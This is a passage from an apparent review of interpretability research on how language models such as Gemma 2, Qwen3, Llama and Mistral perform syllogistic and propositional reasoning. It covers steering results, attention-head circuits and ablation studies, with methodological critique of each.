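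The 96.70% accuracy for Qwen3-14B with steering may be a copying error. The main text gives the same number as the model's step-by-step accuracy, and it is exactly the average of the four group accuracies printed there. Steering could still have produced this result, since 12 errors on the 384 test arguments, with ten of those errors on arguments where logic and belief conflict, would give almost exactly this accuracy and CE. But the ten-point gain needs confirmation.

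Bertolazzi and colleagues chose each model's layer by looking for a lower content effect with little or no loss of accuracy. If they chose it using the same arguments they report results on, those results are somewhat optimistic. They found a lower content effect in all three families and again describe no trend with size.

#### Steering in smaller models

Valentino and colleagues built their steering direction differently, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. They tried a range of positive and negative strengths and reported the best for each model. These results are for prompts without solved examples, with the content effect in percentage points.

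| Model | CE before | CE after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.0 | 6.4 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5 | 17.5 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 14.0 | 78.3 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.4 | 20.8 | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.5 | 1.9 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.4 | 12.9 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.1 | 7.1 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
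| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4 | 1.0 | 88.9 | 89.9 |

Steering doesn't become consistently more or less effective as models get larger. It has no effect on either of the 3B models but helps smaller and larger ones. Within Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the largest model loses the greatest share of its content effect, but in Llama the smallest does.

Part of the improvement may be unrelated to belief. The steering shifts the model's preference for one answer, since negative strengths generally raise accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths generally raise it on invalid ones. This measure of the content effect, like SemEval's, includes such a preference, so reducing the preference lowers the measured effect.

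For the two 3B models, Valentino and colleagues let the sign of the steering strength vary between arguments. One version compares the current activation with stored examples and steers according to whether most of the nearest ones are valid. This raised Llama 3B's accuracy to 92.6% and cut its content effect to 4.0 points. The method partly judges validity for the model, which is possible only because the activations contain more information about validity than the model's answers reflect.

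Maraia and colleagues trained a small network to predict the activations that a model would have if letters replaced the words in a syllogism. Blending in these predictions raised the six models' bias-penalised scores from between 30.2 and 79.4 to between 95.4 and 98.0, and the large differences between the older, smaller models and the newer, larger ones almost disappeared. But the steered accuracy was 4% to 17% higher than the same models' accuracy on real letter syllogisms, so the network must do more than make words look like letters. Its training examples had validity labels, so it may have learned to judge validity itself.

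### Why does step-by-step reasoning help?

Step-by-step reasoning substantially reduces the content effect, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the overlap did not differ significantly between the two prompting styles (p = 0.625), and they leave the reason open.

One possibility is that reasoning gives the model stronger evidence about validity, so an implausible conclusion no longer changes the answer. As a made-up example, suppose a model answers "valid" when its total evidence is above zero, and an implausible conclusion subtracts 1. If a valid argument has an implausible conclusion and logical evidence of 0.5, the total is −0.5, and the model rejects the argument. If reasoning raises the logical evidence to 4, the total is 3, and the model accepts it. The implausible conclusion lowers the total by 1 in both cases but changes only the first answer.

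The activations of Qwen2.5-32B fit this account. When the model answers immediately, its activations for many arguments lie near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", even in late layers. The two groups are tighter and further apart when it reasons step by step.

Where the measurement is taken may also matter. By the last position, the model has usually written out its conclusion and may only need to repeat it. Any effect of reasoning on how the model separates logic from belief would have to show up earlier, while it writes the steps. A non-significant difference among ten models also doesn't prove that the overlap is the same.

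The same account could explain how the content effect can shrink with model size while the overlap persists. A larger model may mix validity and plausibility as much as a smaller one but have stronger evidence about validity. So we can't determine from the cosine alone whether larger models rely more on world knowledge.

### Directions and circuits

A direction summarises what the earlier layers have written to the last position. It can show that validity and plausibility mix there, but not which heads brought the information or which words it came from. A circuit traces that route. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, one head reads the repeated middle term and writes a signal against it. But patching and ablation mainly measure how much a head changes the answer. They don't show whether the head carries world knowledge, so the role of the extra heads that GPT-2 Medium seems to need for false premises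 remains unclear.

Researchers could combine the two methods. Because the residual stream sums the outputs of the model's components, they can calculate how much each head adds along the plausibility direction, then ablate the heads that add most and see whether the content effect falls. Repeating this on models of several sizes from the same family would directly test whether more heads bring world knowledge into the judgement as models grow.

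## Propositional logic in Gemma 2 at 9 and 27 billion parameters

The 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 seem to solve small problems in propositional logic with the same four kinds of attention heads. The larger model connects them differently and has extra heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". However, the two models had different problems to solve, so these differences may have little to do with size.

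In *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-7B. They later added Gemma 2 27B and published the study at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Implies B*. All the terms in the problems are letters, so the results bear on how circuits change with size but not on the influence of world knowledge.

### Two rules, three facts and a question

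Each problem looks like this:

- **Rules:** "A or B implies C" and "D implies E"
- **Facts:** A is true, B is false, and D is true
- **Question:** what is the truth value of C?

The model has to give the shortest proof, "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." Starting with "B is false" or "D is true" would be wrong, because neither fact establishes C.

Hong and colleagues study only the first token of the proof, which is "A" here. The model has to find the rule that ends in C, look up the facts about A and B, and pick the one that determines the answer, all before it writes anything. Later tokens are easier because the model can read the steps it has already written.

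The prompt begins with solved examples, four for Gemma 2 9B and six for Mistral-7B. Half of the test problems ask about the "or" rule and half about the simple rule. D is always true in the test problems, so the model can't succeed by naming the only true letter. Gemma 2 9B gets more than 83% of the problems right. Mistral-7B gets 96% of the simple-rule problems right and 70% of the "or" problems.

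To find the circuit, Hong and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the question. Asking about E instead of C changes the correct first letter from A to D. They ran the model on the original (clean) prompt, replaced one head's output with its value from the altered (corrupted) prompt, and measured how far the model's output shifted from A to D. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. Patching in this direction tests whether a head is necessary.

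### Four families of heads in Gemma 2 9B

The heads with the largest effects fall into four families according to where they attend. As before, 19.11 is head 11 in layer 19.

| Family | Heads | Works at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | The letter in the question | The end of the rule in question |
| Mover | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | The last position | The letter in the question and the two tokens after it |
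| Fact-processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | The last position | The relevant fact |
| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | The last position | The correct letter, in both the rules and the facts |

In the example, head 19.11 attends from the C in the question to the C at the end of "A or B implies C" and to the full stop after it, where language models often store information about the preceding sentence. Head 23.6 moves the information that head 19.11 gathers to the last position, the colon after "Answer". There, head 26.12 attends mainly to "A is true", the fact needed for the proof. Head 30.9 then attends to the letter A in both the rule and the fact, and the model answers "A".

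The order isn't strict, since mover head 20.7 comes before three of the four rule-locating heads and so can carry information only from the fourth, 19.11. Heads 24.5 and 25.7 also attend to the question and the colon, possibly picking up information about the rule, although Hong and colleagues didn't confirm this. All 13 heads are in layers 19 to 30, and eleven more layers follow.

Mistral-7B has the same four families of heads, and some of its heads are very selective. Excluding attention to the solved examples, its rule-locating head 12.9 puts 93% of its attention on the correct letter on average, and its mover head 13.11 puts 54% on the letter in the question, about ten times as much as on any other token. The mover heads in Gemma 2 9B spread their attention somewhat more widely.

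### Swapping the rules and flipping the facts

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether the answer depends on it. Hong and colleagues therefore made two more changes to the prompt, each aimed at one step.

The first change swaps the order of the two rules without changing the answer. If a head that attends to the rule about C gets its keys from the swapped prompt, it will attend to the position where the original prompt has "D implies E". It then copies information about the wrong rule, and the preference for A should fall.

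In Gemma 2 9B, the preference fell most for four sets of keys. Three belong to the rule-locating heads 19.11, 22.5 and 23.12, as the explanation predicts. The fourth belongs to head 17.9, which isn't among the 13, while 21.7 is missing from the list. (Heads in Gemma 2 share their keys in pairs, so this test can't fully separate a head from its partner.)

The second change makes A false and B true, so the correct first letter becomes B. Hong and colleagues replaced the keys in the facts. The sets of keys with strong effects include those of the fact-processing heads 25.7 and 26.12, whose outputs also carried the change towards the answer. Heads 24.5 and 26.0 stood out in neither test, so the evidence for their role is weaker. Heads 23.13 and 27.15 responded too, although they are outside the circuit. Head 23.13 finds the right fact reliably only when the question is about the simple rule,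 and 27.15 looks like another mover. The circuit's 13 heads are therefore the main ones but not a complete list.

The best evidence about decision heads comes from Mistral-7B. Replacing their keys at the facts' tokens hardly affects the answer, so they don't seem to read the truth values directly. But replacing the query of head 19.8 at the last position moves the answer about 27% of the way to the other letter, which suggests that earlier heads determine which letter the decision head attends to.

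### Are 13 heads enough?

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Hong and colleagues ran its heads normally on the original prompt and fixed all other attention heads at their values from the prompt with the other question. They then removed one family of heads at a time. In the table, a score of 1 means the model prefers the correct letter over the other prompt's answer as strongly as the intact model does, and −1 means an equally strong preference for the other answer.

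| Heads that run normally | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The 13 heads make up 2% of the attention heads in Gemma 2 9B and recover 94% of the logit difference. Removing any one family of heads eliminates most of the effect. The fact-processing heads matter least, since without them the model still gives the correct letter a slightly higher logit than the incorrect one.

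A likely reason is that the score compares A with D and leaves out B. A and B both appear in the rule about C, so a model that has found this rule can rank A above D without checking any facts. The 94% therefore mostly measures whether the circuit finds the right rule. The evidence that it also picks the right fact comes from making A false and B true.

"Sufficient" also means less here than in the syllogism study, where Kim and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. Here, the prompts differ only in the question, so the fixed heads still carry information about the same rules and facts. The test shows that 13 heads are enough to make the answer depend on the question in a model that has otherwise processed the problem normally. Hong and colleagues deliberately limit their claim to heads that respond to the question. They call verifying that a reasoning circuit is sufficient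 a major open problem.

After "A is true", the model has to write out the rule it is using. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-7B both reuse their rule-locating and decision heads for this step, which suggests that the heads' roles aren't specific to the first token.

Other models separate these roles less cleanly. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer proofs that spelled out every step, using four models including Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3. As in Gemma 2, heads that read facts and rules came earlier than heads that made decisions. Removing about 3% of all heads reduced the accuracy of individual steps to almost zero. But many heads had several roles. Llama mostly shared heads between reading tasks, while the Qwen models shared them between decisions, so how modular a circuit looks may depend on the model family.

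### "Lazy" reasoning

Hong and colleagues call the reasoning in these models "lazy" because little seems to happen before the question. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-7B, the processing of facts depends on the rule-locating and mover heads, which become active at the question. A model could instead work out that C is true as soon as it has read the facts, then look up the result when asked.

Waiting for the question before reasoning is sensible when the earlier text doesn't reveal what the question will be, but the evidence that the model waits is indirect. The prompts in the main experiment are identical up to the letter in the question, so the activations before that letter are identical too, and patching can't detect any work the model does there. A direct test would train a classifier to predict the truth value of C from the activations just before the question. If the classifier succeeded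 on new problems, that would show that the model does some of the reasoning before the question.

Some preparation does happen in early layers. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found that facts matter most in early layers, while the question matters most in late ones. A model could encode each fact early but combine the facts only after processing the question.

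### What changes at 27 billion parameters

Gemma 2 27B has the same four families of attention heads, and Hong and colleagues report that most of its heads attend in almost the same way as those in the 9B model. They studied the larger model less thoroughly because of limited computing power and report no sufficiency test for it, so we don't know how many heads its circuit needs or whether removing one family would do as much damage as in the 9B model.

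#### Sequential and parallel circuits

Hong and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the answer, excluding any influence through later heads. In the 9B model, the fact-processing heads have weak direct effects and influence the answer mostly through the decision heads. In the 27B model, several of them also affect the answer directly. Hong and colleagues describe the smaller circuit as more sequential and the larger one as more parallel.

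The shapes of the models make this plausible. Gemma 2 27B has three times as many parameters as the 9B model but only four more layers. Most of its extra capacity is in wider layers with twice as many attention heads, which give it much more room for parallel computation but little more for sequential steps. If so, the change would come from the larger model's width and might not appear in a model made larger mainly by adding layers.

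The difference may also depend partly on how the researchers sorted the heads. A head that attends to "A is true" and directly raises the score of A could count as either a fact-processing head or a decision head. Sorting heads by their effect on the output instead of by what they attend to might make the 27B circuit look less parallel. Either way, both models could use the same algorithm, with the larger one combining two steps in some of its heads.

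#### Heads that respond to "and" and "or"

Gemma 2 27B had to solve problems with "and" as well as "or". For example, if the rule is "A and B implies C", with A true and B false, the correct proof starts with "B is false" and concludes that C is undetermined. Changing "and" to "or" in this rule changes the first letter of the correct proof from B to A.

Hong and colleagues used this to look for what they call logical-operator heads. They always asked about the rule with two conditions and made one condition true and the other false, so that only one first letter was correct. Then they swapped "and" and "or" and patched the output of each head from the question onwards.

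Many of the heads that responded were movers and decision heads, as expected, since any head that helps carry the answer will respond when the answer changes. Heads 23.13 and 23.31 stood out because they attend to "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. They also had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads. Two earlier heads, 20.16 and 22.13, feed into this pair and attend to the same word, but they don't reliably find the correct fact. Hong and colleagues illustrate the attention patterns with individual examples because averages didn't capture them well.

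The experiment can't fully separate the operator from the answer, because switching the word always changes the correct letter too. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why this matters. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring one head repaired 82% of the damage that ablating a set of five heads did to clock arithmetic. Moving that head's activation from an addition problem to a subtraction problem made the addition answer more likely, as expected if the head carried the operation. But an activation from another subtraction problem raised the addition answer's score even more, so the head probably carried something broader than the operation.

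A similar control would help here. Suppose the original problem has "A or B", with A true and B false, and a second problem has "A and B", with A false and B true. The correct first letter is A in both. Moving a head's activation from the second problem to the first should push the answer towards B if the head carries the operator, but leave it at A if the head carries only the chosen letter.

### A three-layer model trained only on this task

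Hong and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a longer version of the problem, with five rules. In one set, K implies D, V implies E, and either D or E implies A. Separately, P implies T, and T implies S. If K is true and V is false, a proof of A starts with K. Other problems use "and" in place of "or". The smallest model to get every token of every test proof right had three attention layers with three heads each, and no MLP layers.

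Its second layer writes a signal at the question that indicates the kind of chain being asked about. For a simple chain, such as the one from P to S, a classifier can already read the answer after layer 2 with more than 97% accuracy, and the third layer mostly copies that answer to the end. For a chain with "and" or "or", the third layer attends to the rules and facts instead.

By then, the model has a partial answer. A classifier trained to predict the correct letter from the output of layer 2 always picks a true letter when the operator is "or" and a false one when it is "and", but the letter it picks isn't always correct. Two heads in the third layer identify the two letters at the start of the relevant chain. Combining those letters with the partial answer is enough to find the correct letter, although Hong and colleagues didn't fully confirm that the model does it this way.

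The signal from layer 2 has a causal effect. When Hong and colleagues subtracted it on questions about the simple chain, the model consistently gave the correct first letter for the other chain. When they added it on questions about the other chain, the third layer's attention moved to the question, but the model still failed to give the simple chain's correct letter on more than 90% of the problems.

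The small model is perfectly accurate but less modular than Gemma, because its third layer does different jobs depending on the question. With only nine heads, it has little room for specialized heads. It was also trained only on this task, while Gemma's heads have to be useful for all kinds of text, so the comparison can't show that modularity comes from size.

Hong and colleagues also contrast the small model with the "lazy" larger ones, because it has a partial answer before its last layer. However, the classifier found this partial answer where the proof starts, which is after the question. So the small model takes the steps in a different order, but this doesn't show that it does more work before the question. It also seems to ignore irrelevant information. When the question was about the chain with an operator, classifiers could recover the other chain's answer at most 33% of the time.

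### Size or task?

The extra heads in Gemma 2 27B are the clearest difference between the two circuits, but they are weak evidence about the effect of size. Hong and colleagues studied the 9B model only on problems with "or". That model could solve these by finding a true letter in the relevant rule, without using the word "or". A model that solves problems with "and" as well as "or" must somehow distinguish the two words.

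The three-layer model supports this explanation. A classifier trained on the model's second layer predicts whether the rule has "and" or "or" with more than 98% accuracy. Patching in that layer's state from a problem with the other operator lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to about 71%. So even a model with nine heads represents the operator and uses it when the task requires it. A larger model might be more likely to have separate heads for this, but testing that would require studying the 9B model on the same problems.

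The task less obviously explains the parallel connections, since "and" doesn't require the fact-processing heads to bypass the decision heads. The main weakness here is that there is only one model of each size. Hong and colleagues suggest that size may matter more than model family, partly because Mistral-7B resembles Gemma 2 9B. But the two smaller models shared the easier task, which could also explain their similarity.

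The circuits might also differ partly because the 27B model is more accurate. The main text gives its accuracy as 86%, not far above the 9B model's 83%, but an appendix describes it as nearly perfect. If the appendix is right, the comparison is between a model that almost always solves the task and one that often fails.

The two models were also trained differently. The 9B model learned from a larger model's output probabilities, and *Gemma 2* mentions distillation "from 27B to 9B", which suggests that the larger model was about the size of the 27B model. Distillation may have made the two circuits more alike than they would be if the models had been trained independently. But it can't fully explain the four families, because Mistral-7B also has them.

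#### What a matched test would need

A fair comparison would give both models the same two sets of problems, one with only "or" and one with both "and" and "or". It should use only problems that both models get right, because the 9B model may do badly on "and". If the operator heads disappear from the 27B model's circuit in the first set and appear in the 9B model's circuit in the second, the task explains them. If only the 27B model has them in the second set, size becomes a more likely explanation.

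The researchers would also need to run the same tests on both models, including the sufficiency test, scored for A against B as well as A against D, and a measurement of direct effects as a share of each model's total logit difference. Choosing heads by the same numerical rule in both models would prevent a more thorough search of one model from making its circuit look richer.

Even then, two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Adding Gemma 2 2B would help because it has the same training method and head dimension as the 9B model. However, it was trained on fewer tokens and may not solve the problem well enough to have a working circuit. If the circuit became more parallel from 2B to 9B as well as from 9B to 27B, distillation would be a much less likely explanation.

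## Propositional rules in Qwen3 at 8 and 14 billion parameters

The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 work through propositional logic problems in the same stages and the same order, using a similar mix of attention heads. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same problems, so this size comparison is fairer than the one between the Gemma 2 models, but the larger Qwen3 model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one. The two Qwen3 models differ less from each other than from models of about 8 billion parameters in other families.

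### Eleven rules in one or two steps

A one-step problem states some facts and asks for the value of an expression, as in "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not". The correct next word is "True", because B is false. This example tests one of De Morgan's laws, which says that "not A or not B" is equivalent to "not both A and B". The other ten rules include double negation and contradiction ("A and ¬A" is always false). All the terms are letters, so the problems don't test world knowledge.

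A two-step problem adds an intermediate result, as in "A is True, B is False, C is A and B, D is True, C or D is". The model has to answer both kinds of problem without writing out any steps.

Overall accuracy is almost the same at both sizes, but this hides a difference between the two kinds of problem.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts first, all problems | 87.0 | 87.4 |
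| Facts first, one step | 86.4 | 92.6 |
| Facts first, two steps | 87.6 | 82.7 |
| Expression first, all problems | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Expression first, one step | 79.1 | 88.3 |
| Expression first, two steps | 69.8 | 61.7 |

The 8B and 14B models have similar average accuracy because the larger model is better at one-step problems but worse at two-step problems. Their relative accuracy also depends on the rule. When the facts come first, the 14B model gets every De Morgan problem right, compared with 80.4% for the 8B model, but it does worse on "A or ¬A" (86.1% compared with 98.7%).

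#### Only problems the model can solve

Chen and colleagues altered each problem, usually by changing its facts, to make a second version with the opposite answer. They analysed only the pairs in which a model got both versions right. The study's main limit is that this leaves out everything the models do when they fail.

A model can also get both versions right without working through both steps. In the two-step example above, C is false and D is true, so the answer is "True". The answer to the altered version can be "False" only if D is false, so a model that ignored C and repeated the value of D would get both right.

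When the facts come first, the restriction leaves about 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Qwen3-14B, but only 38% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35% for Mistral-7B, the other two models in the study. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so some of the remaining Llama and Mistral pairs may be lucky guesses. Each model also has its own set of pairs. The two Qwen3 sets probably contain different proportions of one-step and two-step problems, which could explain any small difference between those models.

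### Facts early, expression in the middle, query late

To find out when a model uses each part of the prompt, Chen and colleagues divided the prompt into facts, expression and query. One layer at a time, they replaced the layer's outputs throughout one part with the average over the whole prompt. This did the most harm in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the expression, and in late layers for the query. The three ranges overlap, but their order is the same at 8B and 14B, and for both attention and MLP layers.

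A transformer passes every position through every layer, so the order of the stages doesn't have to follow the order of the prompt. To check whether the facts stage comes first only because the facts come first in the prompt, Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts. The stages stayed in the same order but moved closer together, with the facts one or two layers later and the other two stages a few layers earlier.

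This is good evidence that the order of facts and expression doesn't come from the layout of the prompt, but it is probably weaker evidence about the query. According to the abstract, the reversed prompts put the query before the facts, but patching the end of the query still has a strong effect in them. That would be impossible if the query came first, because the two versions of a problem usually differ only in the facts, and a position can't contain information about later words. The query therefore seems to come last in both layouts, which could explain its late stage.

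### Where the information collects

Chen and colleagues next patched the residual stream one position at a time, copying activations from the original problem into the altered one. Nearly all the effect came from three kinds of position, which they call boundary tokens: the truth values in the facts, the last token of the expression, and the last token of the query. The truth values matter most in early layers, the end of the expression in middle layers, and the end of the query in late layers.

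Two of these three results would hold for almost any model that solves the task. The two versions of the problem differ only at a truth value, so restoring that token before the first layer restores the whole problem. The model answers right after the query, so the information has to be at that position by the last layer. The result for the expression is more informative, because the model gathers the information at the end of the expression when it could have left it spread over the letters and operators. Gemma 2 9B similarly stores information about a rule at the full stop after it.

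The two sizes differ most clearly in how they connect a letter to its truth value. In middle layers, the effect of patching the truth value falls while the effect of patching a reference to the letter rises, which suggests that heads are copying the value to where it is needed. On two-step problems with the expression first, the effect at the references peaks at about 0.41 in the 14B model and 0.15 in the 8B model, measured as the change in the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The 14B model is nevertheless less accurate on these problems (61.7% against 69.8%), so a clearer copying step in the problems a model solves doesn't mean that it solves more of them.

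### Harder problems need the facts for longer

By the late layers, most of the information has moved to the end of the query, but patching the truth values still has some effect, so the model must still be reading from their positions. Chen and colleagues call this "fact retrospection", and it is stronger in two-step problems than in one-step ones.

Late use of the facts also increases with the difficulty of the rule. Problems were grouped by rule and number of steps, with each group's error rate as the measure of difficulty. Each group was compared only with others that had the same number of steps. The correlation between difficulty and late use of the facts averaged 0.449 over the eight combinations of model and prompt order (p = 0.0004), so difficulty accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in late use.

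Chen and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the facts when it can't carry everything forward in a single pass. A simpler possibility is that harder expressions take more layers to evaluate, so the model is still looking up facts in the late layers. In a two-step problem, for instance, it may not use the value of D until it has computed C.

If difficulty is the cause, a larger model should need the facts for less time on problems that are easier for it. The study doesn't test this directly, and its definition of "late" makes the models hard to compare. Late layers start at layer 24 in both Qwen3 models, so they make up the last third of the 8B model but the last 40% of the 14B model. They make up the last half of Llama and the last quarter of Mistral. The correlation avoids this problem because Chen and colleagues rescaled the measurements separately for each model and prompt order.

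### Three kinds of head

Chen and colleagues sorted the important attention heads into three roles according to where they attend:

- **Splitting heads** attend to the commas that separate the parts of the prompt. Most are in early layers.
- **Transmission heads** attend to earlier tokens within the same part and carry their information to its end. Most are in middle layers.
- **Fact-retrieval heads** attend from the expression or the query back to the words "True" and "False". They are most common from the middle layers onwards, and they resemble the fact-processing heads in Gemma 2.

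According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 8B model has 36 layers of 32 heads (1,152 in total) and the 14B model has 40 layers of 40 heads (1,600). We can use these totals to express the counts for prompts with facts first as shares of each model's heads.

| Role | 8B: heads | 8B: share of all heads | 14B: heads | 14B: share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 66 | 5.7% | 87 | 5.4% |
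| Transmission | 129 | 11.2% | 169 | 10.6% |
| Fact-retrieval | 175 | 15.2% | 217 | 13.6% |
| All three | 370 | 32.1% | 473 | 29.6% |

The 14B model has more heads in every role than the 8B model, but they make up a slightly smaller share of its total heads. The mix of roles is nearly identical, with fact-retrieval heads making up 47% of the classified heads at 8B and 46% at 14B. Prompt order changes the mix much more than size does. Putting the expression first raises the number of splitting heads from 66 to 116 at 8B and from 87 to 170 at 14B.

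These totals depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues selected the heads, so they don't measure the size of a circuit. They ablated each head, kept those with the largest effects in the whole model, and added the top heads from each layer, which guarantees some heads from every layer, however little they matter. A different cutoff would have given different totals, which is one reason a third of all heads qualify here but only 2% did in Gemma 2 9B.

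The selected heads then received a score for each role. For fact retrieval, the score was:

f − 0.20i − 0.15b + 0.20t − 0.10e + 0.08s

Here f measures attention to the truth values, i attention within the same clause, and b attention to boundaries. The largest single attention weight is t, e is how spread out the attention is, and s is how stable the pattern is. Chen and colleagues put these measurements on a common scale, then assigned each head the role with the highest score. The method would probably find all three roles in almost any model, because of this scaling and because it had no category for heads that fit none of the roles. The similar mix of roles at 8B and 14B is better evidence of a shared organisation than the presence of all three, but part of that similarity could also come from the method.

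### What happens without these heads

To test whether the heads matter, Chen and colleagues mean-ablated the most important heads in each role and measured how this changed the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. For example, a change of −0.34 would take a model from 97% on the correct answer and 3% on the wrong one to 80% and 20%. These are the results for Qwen3-14B with facts first.

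| Heads ablated | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Random heads outside the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads, and that both matter more than splitting heads. The results clearly show that splitting heads matter least, but fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads only when larger sets are removed. Removing 8 or 16 transmission heads does more damage than removing the same number of fact-retrieval heads.

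The comparison with random heads confirms only that the selected heads matter, not that their roles do. Chen and colleagues selected heads largely because ablating them did harm, and the random heads come from outside that selection. Testing whether the roles matter would require comparing the heads in each role with a random sample of selected heads.

The two models may differ in how much they depend on their splitting heads. When the facts come first in the prompt, ablating eight of these heads lowers accuracy from 96.6% to 84.6% in the 8B model, but only from 94.8% to 90.4% in the 14B model. The larger model has more splitting heads, so eight are a smaller share, but even ablating 16 lowers its accuracy by only 6.6 points. When the expression comes first, the pattern is the same for small sets of heads, but ablating 64 lowers accuracy more in the 14B model (34 points) than in the 8B model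 (24 points). The larger model may have more backup for its splitting heads, which fails once enough of those heads are ablated.

### Llama and Mistral

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B are about the same size as Qwen3-8B but much less accurate, at 63.9% and 65.1% when the facts come first. They go through the same stages in the same order, but they reach the facts and the expression in earlier layers and depend more on the query throughout. When Chen and colleagues patched individual positions, the truth values had the strongest effects in Qwen3, while in Llama the end of the query had a stronger effect than the truth values, and Mistral was in between.

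These differences are hard to see in the head counts. Llama has 32 layers of 32 heads, according to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study of how models store earlier text. With facts first, 323 of its 1,024 heads received a role, or 32%, the same share as in Qwen3-8B. The selection procedure was the same for both models, so the match may reflect the procedure more than the models.

The model families differ more clearly under ablation. In Mistral, removing eight splitting heads lowers accuracy from 99.4% to 47.0%, but removing random heads also lowers it severely, so the model seems fragile in general. In Llama, accuracy falls to about 55% whichever role is ablated, and removing more heads hardly changes it. Such constant accuracy suggests that the ablated model gives the same answer to nearly every prompt.

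Llama's result is also hard to interpret because the model gets only 60.2% of these test prompts right even before the ablation, although the experiments are supposed to use problems that each model can solve. Its accuracy could therefore fall by only about five points, so the test can't show whether its heads have separate roles.

Chen and colleagues believe that all four models use the same mechanism, but that models with spare capacity implement it more cleanly. If so, capacity must depend on more than the number of parameters, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B have almost the same number. The two less accurate models come from different families from the more accurate ones, so the differences could be due to either model family or accuracy.

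### Written-out proofs at 4 and 8 billion parameters

Nguyen and colleagues also compared sizes within Qwen3, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, in a study of written-out proofs that included Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Each proof keeps a list of known facts and adds to it by applying one rule at a time. At each step, the models were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. Nguyen and colleagues changed the relevant fact or rule in the prompt and used patching to find the heads that responded.

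Llama mostly uses the same heads for different reading tasks, while the Qwen models use the same heads for different decisions. For instance, Llama's heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 each read facts, rules and the conditions of rules. Llama also relies more on a single head to choose a rule. Its strongest head has an effect of more than 30%, compared with a little over 12% in the Qwen models.

Qwen3 4B and 8B are unusually easy to compare because both have 36 layers of 32 heads, and the 8B model gets its extra parameters from wider layers. They divide up the work in the same pattern, while Llama, which is as large as the 8B model, has a different one. This suggests that the division depends more on a model's family than on its size. However, the pattern is based on only the five strongest heads for each role, and models may also share lower-ranked heads.

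The heads aren't specific to logic either. Removing about 3% of all heads, drawn from every role, also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, considerably more than removing the same number of random heads. Removing only the heads for a single type of decision hurt MMLU performance about as much as removing random heads. A difference in these heads between model families could therefore reflect how the models process text in general, not only how they reason.

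### Punctuation and layer swaps

Other comparisons between families show even larger differences. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). All three did badly on simple logic questions, so the researchers fine-tuned them to 93–96% accuracy. A typical question is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

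The first experiment set activations to zero either at the full stops and question marks or at every other position. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the activations at the punctuation were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. The same was true of only one layer in DeepSeek-Coder and none in Gemma 2. So other models may collect less information at boundary tokens than Qwen3, Llama and Mistral do.

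Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the activations of one layer with those of another to see whether layers have distinct functions. The layers were hard to exchange when the rules had the form "if ... then", and easier to exchange when the rules were about "all" things of some kind. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 were distinctive, while DeepSeek-Coder's layers became more interchangeable on prompts that contained rules.

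A second test points to the same difference between the rules. The researchers replaced the end of one rule with the end of another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. With "if ... then" rules, the answer changed about half the time in GPT-2's first layer but only about 5% of the time from layer 6 onwards, so by then the model had already used that part of the rule. With "all" rules, it changed at least 40% of the time at every layer in all three models. The stages that Chen and colleagues describe may therefore not apply to every kind of logical rule.

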